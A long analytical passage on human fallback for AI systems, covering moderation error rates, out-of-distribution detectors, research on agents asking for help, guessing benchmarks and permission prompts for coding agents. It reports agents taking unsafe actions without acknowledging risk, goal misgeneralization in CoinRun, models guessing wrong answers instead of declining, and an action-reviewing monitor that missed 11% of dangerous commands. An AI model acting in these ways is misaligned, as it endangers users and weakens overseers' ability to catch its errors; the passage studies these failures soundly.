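Software removes most of what it can recognise from the item itself, such as a naked body or a spam link. People make most of the decisions that depend on who is talking to whom, since a threat between friends may be a joke. Appeals over nudity succeed much more often than appeals over bullying. This may be because people had already prevented many mistakes in the bullying cases, or because a second reviewer tends to read an ambiguous insult the same way as the first.

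Other platforms also reverse many decisions. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that the platforms overturned about 30% of them.

These rates apply only to removals that people appealed, not to all removals. Facebook received about one appeal for every eleven removals, presumably from people who felt wronged, and restored 3.3% of what it had removed. The share removed by mistake is probably higher, because many people don't appeal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of Facebook's removals worldwide were correct at the end of June 2026. If 9% of the European removals in 2025 were mistakes, Facebook wrongly removed 2.1 million items, and appeals corrected at most 37% of them.

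Authors also have no reason to appeal when the platform wrongly leaves their posts up. Users who had reported posts complained 1.9 million times about Facebook's decisions, and Facebook then removed about 10% of the items. But nobody complains about a threat when everyone in the group approves of it, or about a scam its victims have not yet noticed.

TikTok reports a much lower error rate. In the second half of 2025, its software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of those decisions were correct, according to Social Media Today. With 112 million removals, a 2.4% error rate would still mean about 2.5 million mistakes in six months. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of the year, so the error rate seems to have tripled. However, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the later total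 includes comments for the first time. These may be harder to judge because they are short and often make sense only next to the video.

Changes in how companies count reports can have even larger effects. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a study by the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, found that Snapchat's count of user reports about sexual exploitation of minors fell from 50,000 a month to about 100 after the company changed how it classified them. It also found that 70% of Facebook's own moderation decisions were in a vague "other" category.

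### Languages with many reviewers and few

Meta publishes the share of automated removals that it later reversed in each EU language, and this share tends to be higher in languages with more reviewers. If human fallback matters, we might expect the opposite, with the most mistakes in the languages with the fewest reviewers. In the first half of 2025, the six languages with more than 300 reviewers had an average reversal rate of 17.5%, while the eight with fewer than 25 averaged 11.4%. Spanish had 3,045 reviewers and a rate of 20.6%, and Estonian had three reviewers and a rate of 6.4%.

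These error rates do not show that the software is three times as good at Estonian, because a removal counts as an error only if Meta reverses it. With three reviewers, there are few people to recognise a wrongly removed Estonian joke. The software may also act only on the most obvious violations in Estonian and leave the rest up. Maltese, which had one reviewer, had the highest error rate, at 24.7%, so the number of reviewers is a poor predictor of the error rate.

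A fair comparison would have fluent speakers judge random posts in each language, both removed and left up, without knowing what the software did. Some platforms might struggle to find those speakers on their own staff. The Danish study found that none of the eight social networks it examined covered all 24 official EU languages, and that TikTok had cut its Danish-speaking moderators from 27 to 11 since 2023.

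### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020 the pandemic kept YouTube's 10,000 moderators from coming in to work, and the company let its software remove videos that it would normally have sent to them for review. YouTube said it had to choose between removing too little and too much, and it chose too much.

In the invented example, the platform would face the same choice without reviewers. It could leave up everything scoring below 0.95 and miss 3,850 violations, or remove everything scoring above 0.3, which would raise removals from 5,400 to 10,000 and make 46% of them wrong.

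YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June, roughly double the usual number. Creators appealed about 325,000 of the removals, according to International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*. About half of the appeals succeeded, compared with the usual quarter, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice as Many Videos After Switch to AI Moderation*. If creators appealed at their usual rate, YouTube restored about four times as many videos as normal. YouTube then returned to human review.

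This is good evidence that YouTube's earlier record depended on its reviewers, as the avoidance reading predicts. It is weaker evidence about how good the classifier was, because YouTube lowered the bar for removal at the same time. The software is also now more than six years old.

### Fewer reviewers since 2025

Platforms are now deliberately replacing human moderators with newer software. The number of Meta's moderators for the EU fell 23%, from about 7,700 to 5,900, between its March 2026 report and the next one, according to Social Media Today. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI did half of the company's content review by June. *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, would do more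 than 90% of the review for some formats by the end of the year. Software already made most removals, so these figures probably refer to the content that used to go to people. TikTok is making similar cuts, and *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of workers.

The effects are hard to separate from those of Meta's January 2025 decision to search for fewer kinds of violation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says Meta had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that in the first quarter, when mistakes had halved, total removals had fallen by as much as 50%. If mistakes and removals both fall by half, the share of removals that are wrong stays the same.

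Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of what people viewed on Facebook at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20–0.21%, about three times the original level. Meta has attributed the increases to more sharing of such content, its efforts to avoid mistakes, changes in how reviewers label the samples, and real-world events. All of these explanations may be true, but the figures cannot show how much of the rise would have happened with the old filters and staff.

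The figures since Meta began using the newer models are more encouraging. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that just over 87% of removals on Instagram and 90% on Facebook were correct. By mid-2026, these figures had risen to about 92% and 91%, despite the smaller staff. In the first half of 2026, nudity's share of Facebook views also fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to large language models closing gaps in enforcement. Together, these results are the best published evidence that newer models can do more of the moderation without wrongly removing more posts.

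The nudity figure should be read with some caution, because Meta had said it would start using AI to measure violations as well as to find them, and a change in measurement can change the figure by itself. When Meta changed its reviewers' training in late 2025, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, a change as large as the later fall on Facebook.

User reports are also hard to interpret. In the first half of 2026, reports of terrorist content on Instagram rose by 38%, while reports of bullying on Facebook fell by 30%. The two networks share reviewers, so staff cuts alone are unlikely to explain both changes.

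### Meta's case for newer models

Meta argues that its newer models handle unfamiliar posts better than the reviewers they replace. Meta (2026) reports that the models work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and adapt to new slang and code words. In early tests, they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a model takes over only after it has consistently beaten the existing system, and people still decide appeals over disabled accounts.

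A model trained on a wide range of text may know a slang term that a reviewer has never heard, and it can compare thousands of accounts at once. A reviewer who sees a password change, a login from a new city and an edited profile separately might find each of them harmless.

However, the published tests cover only part of what reviewers do. Software already made 78% of Facebook's European removals for sexual solicitation in early 2025. Meta gives no comparable results for bullying or incitement, where people made more than 80% of the removals, and no results by language. Meta could easily test the claim about slang by measuring accuracy on expressions that appeared after the model's training ended, but it has not published such a figure.

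Replacing reviewers also reduces the supply of fresh human labels. If a model decides the doubtful posts and engineers train its successor on those decisions, the new version could repeat the old one's misreading of a new phrase, and comparing the two would not reveal the error. It would help if people reviewed a random 1% of doubtful posts without seeing the model's answers. In the example, they would review 80 posts instead of 8,000, and if the model were wrong about a tenth of those, they would find about eight mistakes.

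## Whether a model can tell when it needs help

Any model that triggers its own handovers is protected only against the shifts it detects, as with the moderation filter that gives a new insult a score of 0.1. The worked example of models A and B assumed that the handover caught 95% of inputs from outside the operating domain. If it caught only half, model B's errors on the missed inputs would rise from 200 to 2,000 per million total inputs.

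Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input is unlike the training data. How well it works depends heavily on the kind of change the detector has to find.

### Unusual appearance and unusual meaning

How strange an input looks is not a reliable sign of whether it calls for a different response. A bus covered in a film advert may resemble nothing in the training images, but a car should still treat it as a bus. A school bus with its stop arms out looks almost the same as one with its arms folded, but the law requires traffic to stop when the arms are out. If a car's model had been trained only on buses with folded arms, a detector of unusual appearance might well flag the advert and miss the stop arms.

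Besides the rare European traffic sign mentioned earlier, Hodge and colleagues describe signs that the training data cover but the model failed to learn, perhaps because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Comparing such a sign with the training data reveals nothing unusual, because the data include signs like it.

Sometimes the training data doesn't determine the right response. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the AI safety researcher Benjamin Plaut gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop. If someone then leaves a vase there, everything the robot learned is consistent with breaking it being good, bad or neutral. A better learning method would not help. The robot has to ask a person, and it will do so only if its software detects that the vase might matter.

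### Three families of detector

The cheapest detectors use the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each possible answer i a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The system refers a case to a person if the model's highest probability for any answer falls below a threshold, much as in Chow's reject option. Variants instead use the gap between the top two probabilities, or the entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers.

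These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 94%, and so do logits of 1, −2 and −3, although the lower logits may mean that the input matches none of the answers well. Some detectors therefore use the highest logit instead of the probability, or a score called energy that combines all the logits. These detectors still fail if a strange input produces a high logit. For example, a model might mistake street art for a bus and give "bus" a high logit.

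A detector can instead measure how far a new input is from the training data. Deep SVDD, a widely used method, trains a separate network to map the training inputs into a small sphere, then flags any new input that lands too far from the centre. This can catch an input on which the model is confidently wrong. But the detector needs a way to separate important differences from unimportant ones. The number of changed pixels is a poor guide, because new wallpaper changes thousands of pixels in an image and a school bus's stop arm may change only a few dozen.

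The third approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and hand over to a human when they disagree. The models tend to agree where the data determine the answer and have more freedom to differ elsewhere. The ideal version is El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule, under which the system answers only when every candidate model that fits the data agrees. In practice, five or ten models have to represent all the candidates, and if they have all learned the same shortcut, they will agree on the same wrong answer.

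All three families also raise false alarms, which the earlier example left out. If that detector flagged 5% of the ordinary inputs as well as 95% of the outside ones, people would receive 68,000 cases per million inputs instead of 19,000, and 72% of them would be false alarms. That gives a company a strong reason to make the detector less sensitive, which lets more of the outside inputs through.

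Having a detector does not show that a model copes with unfamiliar inputs, so safety engineers can claim little from its presence. Hodge and colleagues describe a detector as a monitor that runs alongside the model and helps to show when the assumptions behind the safety argument no longer hold. Developers must also specify what happens after an alert, from the immediate action to the eventual repair. Engineers could reasonably claim that the detector misses no more than a stated share of named shifts, and that the system can reach a safe state in the time left after an alert. Tests of these claims do not cover shifts that nobody thought to include.

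### The coin at the right-hand wall

Detection can fail badly when two goals coincide in training, as a simple video game called CoinRun shows. An agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns points. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn rewards.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents on video game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still ran, jumped and dodged competently, but they tended to pass the coin and head for the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agents could not have learned from the rewards whether the goal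 was the coin or the end of the level, because in training reaching one always meant reaching the other.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent could avoid failure by asking for help. The researchers trained a second agent on levels with the coin in random places and used it as the expert. At each step, the original agent either chose its own move or asked the expert for one. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels, and compared methods that asked equally often so that none could do better by asking more.

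Researchers tried five rules for when the agent should ask for help, each based on its confidence, with thresholds taken from the original levels. For example, one threshold was set so that the agent would have asked 20% of the time before the coin moved. On the new levels, the agent still asked almost exactly 20% of the time. Moving the coin seems to have left the agent about as confident overall as before.

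All five confidence rules did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. Deep SVDD did better than these rules, especially when it used the agent's internal features instead of the raw screen. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat the confidence rules and roughly equalled Deep SVDD.

The timing of the questions probably explains this. Under the confidence rules, the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended, and rarely when it came to the coin. Random questions were spread over the whole level, so the expert could often steer the agent before it had passed the coin.

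To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs on the changed levels to decide when to request help. Developers could not do this for a shift that has not happened yet. Both programs beat every other method by a wide margin. The program that received the screen as input requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the original agent's internal features, and it requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was.

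The researchers infer that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. Their evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm, but the inference makes sense because an agent that runs to the wall gets its reward without having to recognise a coin. If they are right, no threshold on this agent's confidence or internal features could make it ask for help in response to a misplaced coin.

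More varied training removes the problem in this game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins placed anywhere. This gives some support to the robustness reading, because a little variety in training was enough for the agent to handle positions it had never seen. But the developers had to know to vary the coin's position.

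### Asking after a long time without success

Plaut, who also worked on the coin study, describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the expert keeps control for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. Two simple rules did best, one that used the highest probability as a measure of confidence and one that gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at each step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble of models did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels from the start.

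According to Plaut, asking for help with a fixed chance at each step works because an agent that has worked on a level for a while without solving it should probably get help. The rule doesn't track time, but the longer a level lasts, the more likely the agent is to have asked. With a 0.5% chance per step, the agent has a 22% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 78% chance by step 300. If successes are quick and failures take much longer, most handovers happen on levels that the agent was failing.

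This is nearly the same rule as the random baseline in the 2024 study. The confidence rule moved from well behind it to level with it, likely because asking for help at the wall is late but still in time if the expert can then take over and walk back to the coin.

As Plaut points out, waiting works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. Waiting would also suit a robotaxi stuck behind a parked lorry, but not one about to drive into a flooded road. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of robot failure and proposes a separate detector for each. Erratic movements can knock things over, so a monitor has to catch them quickly. A robot that moves smoothly but makes no progress can be identified only by watching it for longer.

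A time limit can be very effective for the slower kind of failure. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) tested a trigger on four robot tasks. The trigger fires if the robot has almost stopped moving once a run has taken at least 20% longer than three quarters of the successful runs in training. In 400 test runs it caught all 208 failures, so its true miss rate on these tasks is probably below 2%. It also fired in 18% of the successful runs, from 3% on one task to 37% on another. A warehouse could tolerate these false alarms if someone is nearby, but the 2% limit doesn't apply to new tasks.

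Elaborate detectors sometimes do as well as simple rules or better, but they are unreliable enough that developers should compare the two. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Confidence scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten, and asking for help at random again did surprisingly well. Rules trained with access to the test conditions did much better than the best ordinary method in ten environments, so better timing of requests for help could still improve results a lot.

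The experts in these experiments were programs that never tired or misread a scene, and the agents had mostly failed to master the shifts they were tested on. A robotaxi company's detector may do better. The company could test this by comparing its cars' requests for help with the same number of randomly timed checks. If the requests caught barely more errors in the cars' plans than the random checks did, they would give remote staff little information about where the danger was.

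### A theorem about asking for help

Under some conditions, a system that asks for help can provably become both safe and independent. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a system that receives an input x at each step t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μₜ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at that step if the action is y, and let π(x) be the mentor's action. The chance of getting through T steps is the product of the chances at each step, and the system's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

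R = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and the system has a 96% chance, the regret is 0.03. Most learning theory requires only that the average error per step shrink, which is too weak when mistakes are irreparable. With an extra risk of one in 10,000 per step, the chance of having avoided a catastrophe after 10,000 steps is only 37%.

The paper first proves that, in the worst case, any system that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into more and more sections. The right action in each section is unrelated to the right action in the others, so the system can only guess in sections where it has not asked.

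Three assumptions rule this out:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. It need not be perfect, but the guarantee only brings the system close to the mentor's level, so a careless mentor makes it worth little.
- That policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn from examples.
- Similar inputs call for similar actions, in the sense that |μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Copying what the mentor did for another input x′ adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two inputs.

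The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and gives less weight to those that the mentor's answers contradict. It queries the mentor occasionally at random to keep learning, and also whenever the mentor has not already given the proposed answer for a sufficiently similar input. Learning from the answers keeps mistakes rare, while the similarity check limits how much risk each one adds. For example, 1,000 mistakes that each add a risk of one in 100,000 would add about 1% in total.

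For inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of steps, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The number of questions grows no faster than about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which is slower than T. Over a long enough period, the system therefore becomes almost as safe as its mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

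*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to systems whose actions change the situations they later face, and which must do a job well besides avoiding disaster. It also improves the limit on questions to about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Even so, halving the guaranteed rate of questions takes 2^(2n+2) times as many steps. That is 16 times as many when n is 1 and about 4 million times as many when n is 10, and a camera image contains far more than ten numbers. Real systems could do much better than this worst case, particularly if they started with existing data, but the researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

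The more serious limitation is that the system must measure distances between inputs perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, the distance measure would have to place the two spots far apart. In CoinRun, it would have to treat a coin in the middle of the level as very different from a coin at the wall, which is the difference the detectors missed.

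### Robotaxis and clinics against the assumptions

Both papers mention doctors and backup drivers as possible mentors, but neither tests whether real services meet the assumptions. The records in earlier sections allow a rough comparison.

| Assumption | Robotaxis | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| The mentor answers before the system acts | Often, if the car can stop and wait; not for sudden hazards or in a blackout | Usually, for scans and prescription renewals |
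| The mentor is consistent and nearly always safe | Doubtful, given the wrong answer in Austin | Partly; clinicians disagree and may defer to the model |
| Similar inputs call for similar actions | Doubtful near stop arms, cones and hand signals | Plausible for many images, less so if the record omits a pregnancy |
| The system recognises every unfamiliar input | No evidence that it does | No evidence that it does |
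| The system learns from the answers | Yes, through later retraining | Depends on the product; DERM does not update itself |

Clinics come closer than driving to meeting the theorem's requirements, mainly because a patient can usually wait a day for a dermatologist. Neither field can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly, as the theorem requires, so the theorem supports the general policy of asking for help with unfamiliar inputs but guarantees nothing about Waymo or DERM.

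Waymo says that its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. The theorem would lead us to expect this of a system that is learning well, but a model that was becoming overconfident would also make fewer requests. An outsider would need to know the error rate on the miles without a request to tell the two apart.

### Patients whom the threshold serves badly

A single confidence threshold can work well on average but badly for a group that is rare in the training data. Suppose a skin model sees 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom belong to such a group. In the common group, the model is mostly unsure when it is wrong, so the threshold sends 360 of its 450 errors to a human. In the rare group, the model is often unsure about harmless marks and confident about the cancers it misreads, so the threshold sends only 20 of its 100 errors to a human.

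| | Common group | Rare group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate with no handover | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |
| Share handed to a clinician | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Error rate on the cases the model decides | 1.1% | 11.4% | 1.9% |

Abstention cuts the overall error rate by about two thirds. But patients in the rare group wait for a clinician three times as often, and when the model does decide their cases, its error rate is slightly higher than if it had never abstained. A hospital that published only the right-hand column would not notice these effects on the rare group.

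These numbers are invented, but uneven performance is a real problem. Plaut cites research in which face-classification models trained mostly on white faces did poorly on other faces, while the same kind of model trained on a balanced set did better overall and more consistently, so better data can help both groups. Until a developer has such data, a fixed rule is safer than relying on the model's confidence. For example, NHS England keeps a second read for patients with black or brown skin, which protects them even when DERM's classification is wrong with high confidence. Hospitals could also report coverage and error rates separately for each group.

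### Stopping when nobody can answer

Sometimes no mentor is available. Plaut describes work with Liaw on a system that must choose at each step between its trained policy and a safe fallback that earns no reward. This system also has to measure how unfamiliar its situation is. A harmless fallback does not always exist, however. A robotaxi that stops in its lane avoids a crash but may hold up an ambulance.

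Software agents can often quit a task. Bonagiri and colleagues, whose 2025 study Plaut summarises, gave 12 language models 144 tasks that required tools such as web browsing or coding. Instructing the models to quit if they could not rule out harm raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Telling them only that they could quit raised safety by 0.17. The models could evidently recognise some risky situations but didn't act on this without a prompt. The study did not test a general reminder to be careful, so the option of quitting may not explain all of the improvement.

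An agent that notices a mistake should probably hand the task over instead of trying to repair it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 runs by AI agents. In software engineering, the agents recovered from their first mistake 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it. In tasks that involved operating a computer, they recovered 18% of the time if they had noticed it and 16% if they had not. A person alerted to the mistake might have done better. But the agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk, so handing over only when they expressed concern would have missed nearly all of those actions. An independent check of the whole run is more likely to catch them, since more than half occurred at steps that the reference labels marked as correct.

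## Whether general-purpose models succeed without a restricted domain

Chatbots are the strongest counterexample to the avoidance reading. More than a billion people use AI, and they can ask a general-purpose model for a recipe, a summary of a contract or a computer program in almost any language. They are not limited to requests the model is known to handle. If models coped only with inputs people had selected for them, a product that accepts nearly everything should fail so often that most users would give up on it.

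Developers of general-purpose models do set some limits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model it had "made safe for general use". Its successor, Fable 5.1, blocks some high-risk work in cybersecurity and scientific research, according to TechSpot, and approved organisations can use a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic blocks requests for malware because the model might write it well, so blocking them does little to make the model's record look better. A robotaxi company's geofence, by contrast, excludes places where the car might drive badly, such as steep streets.

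The fact that a general-purpose model accepts any request doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar ones. Developers train these models on a large part of the public internet, so a request that seems unusual to the user may resemble thousands of training examples. They try to make as few requests as possible unfamiliar to the model, rather than keeping unfamiliar requests away from it. Nobody publishes what share of requests actually differ from the training data.

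Users also narrow the domain themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for almost half of a sample of nearly a million actions by AI agents. The sample overstates this share somewhat, because programming takes many small steps. Still, people seem to use agents most where they can test the results and undo mistakes, and they presumably stop asking for things that keep going wrong.

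### The user as the fallback

Brooks's second law, that successful AI usually has a person in the loop, suggests another reply, that the user is the fallback. Someone who asks for ten slogans and uses one has discarded nine, and nobody records those nine as failures. A programmer runs the model's code before relying on it and asks for a correction if it crashes.

How well users can catch a model's errors depends on whether checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is often true of code and nearly always true of slogans. It is much less true of a translation into a language the user can't read or a fact the user didn't already know, so the people who most need an answer may be the least able to reject a wrong one.

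Benchmarks score a model's answers before any user can discard or repair them, so they can show how much of the model's success remains without that help.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture aren't steaming. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a family counted only if the model got every variant right on every attempt.

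OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the stricter score, with 92.4%. It failed about one in thirteen families of questions, and a single wrong answer is enough to fail a family. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, mistakenly describes this as about one in thirteen easy questions.

A model has four attempts at each of four variants and must get all 16 answers right to pass a family. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual pass rate is 86%, so errors cluster in certain families. An overall error rate of 3%, concentrated in the 14% of families that fail, means an average of between three and four wrong answers in 16. The best models are therefore usually right even in the families they fail, and all five solved every question at least once in four tries.

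The single-try score describes the typical performance that a person asking one question is likely to get. The stricter score is closer to worst-case performance, but it still averages over mild variations, so a determined adversary could probably find worse cases. But the exam probably overstates how often a model fails on everyday questions, because it includes only questions whose original version at least one of five earlier models got wrong.

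Only some of these failures involve distribution shift. A model can answer a question correctly three times and wrongly the fourth, with no change in the input. Restricting which inputs the model accepts could not prevent that error without also blocking the correct answers, but asking several times and comparing the answers might catch it. Failure on a close variant of a question is better evidence of trouble with distribution shift, although the shift is small.

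Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A user looking at the same picture would notice most of these mistakes, but a user who can see the answer at a glance has little reason to ask. The errors matter more when an agent works alone. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that small error rates compound over a long task. An agent that was 97% accurate at each step and could not repair its mistakes would get through 23 steps without an error slightly less than half the time.

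### Guessing when the model does not know

A model that recognised the limits of its knowledge would need less checking. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures this ability directly, without the detectors discussed earlier. The test consists of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The model can decline to answer, and wrong guesses are penalised. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the test on new models.

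General-purpose models differ widely in how often they guess on questions they cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

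A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves correct answers out of the denominator:

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

For example, Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%, and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it gets about 12% wrong, and its guessing rate is about 57%. The table compares it with two invented models.

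| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% | 13% |
| Invented cautious model | 400 | 24 | 576 | 4% | 6% |
| Invented tiny model | 50 | 76 | 874 | 8% | 60% |

The last column is roughly the selective risk, which is what matters to a user who has just received a definite answer. The guessing rate measures abstention, so a model can score well on it even if it answers few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a guessing rate of 8%, among the lowest.

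The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose an earlier version of Fable got 600 questions right, got 120 wrong and declined 280. Its guessing rate would be 30%. If the new version answered 190 of the declined questions correctly and changed nothing else, the rate would rise to 57%, even though the number of wrong answers stayed the same.

Even so, a rate above 50% means that some of the strongest models give a wrong answer more often than not when they don't have the right one. For factual questions, the main fallback is then the user, who is least able to catch the error in these cases. The low rates show that how often a model guesses is partly the developer's choice. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains that leaderboards that rank models by accuracy reward guessing, and reports that two older OpenAI models declined 52% and 1% of the questions on the same test.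 The rate also depends on settings, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

### Whole projects with nobody to repair them

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of what models can do without a user's help. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. A project counts as a success if judges consider the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. Nobody picks the best of several drafts or fixes the last few faults.

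In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on about 21% each.

The starting figure supports Brooks. General-purpose models were already very popular in October 2025, when the best agent could finish only one project in 40 to a professional standard, so their usefulness must have depended heavily on people who gave them manageable pieces of work and repaired the results. The rise to 41.3% is much harder to attribute to such help, because the test doesn't allow it. Users may still help, but the models do far more of the work themselves than they did a year earlier.

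We can't tell from the rise how much better the models cope with distribution shift. A developer could raise the score by building a model that adapts to unfamiliar work, or by training on so many floor plans and product videos that such projects become familiar. Either would be valuable to a client. To distinguish them, the index would need separate results for kinds of work that were rare in training, or that depended on tools released after training ended. A developer would have to help with the first comparison, since outsiders don't know what is in the training data.

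A client would also want to know which projects had gone well. Out of 100 projects, Fable 5.2 would deliver about 41 acceptable results and 59 unacceptable ones. If it flagged most of the 59, the client could use the others with only light checking, but if it delivered all 100 with equal confidence, someone would have to inspect every one. The success rate is the same in both cases. It also counts a slightly clumsy video the same as a building plan with a missing staircase.

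### Permission prompts and other limits on agents

Discarding a bad answer doesn't restore files that an agent has deleted, so developers also limit what agents can do while they work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the company's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users could instead run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps its mistakes from doing damage elsewhere, or turn off the approval prompts. Programmers can also review the finished changes before adding them to a shared program.

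In Anthropic's sample, 80% of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one such safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and could not see everything that customers had built. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%), where it might matter most, than for the simplest (87%), probably because approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them.

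A person in the loop may not be checking much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. The approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. But when 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts, much as research on vigilance would predict.

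An automated check that uses another model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so adding the human check would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. In the Swedish mammography study, by contrast, people and the AI missed different cancers, so each was a useful backup for the other.

The testers worked on code that was not their own, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less. But Simon Willison, a software developer independent of the company, agrees that constant requests for approval won't produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the automated check still let 11% through.

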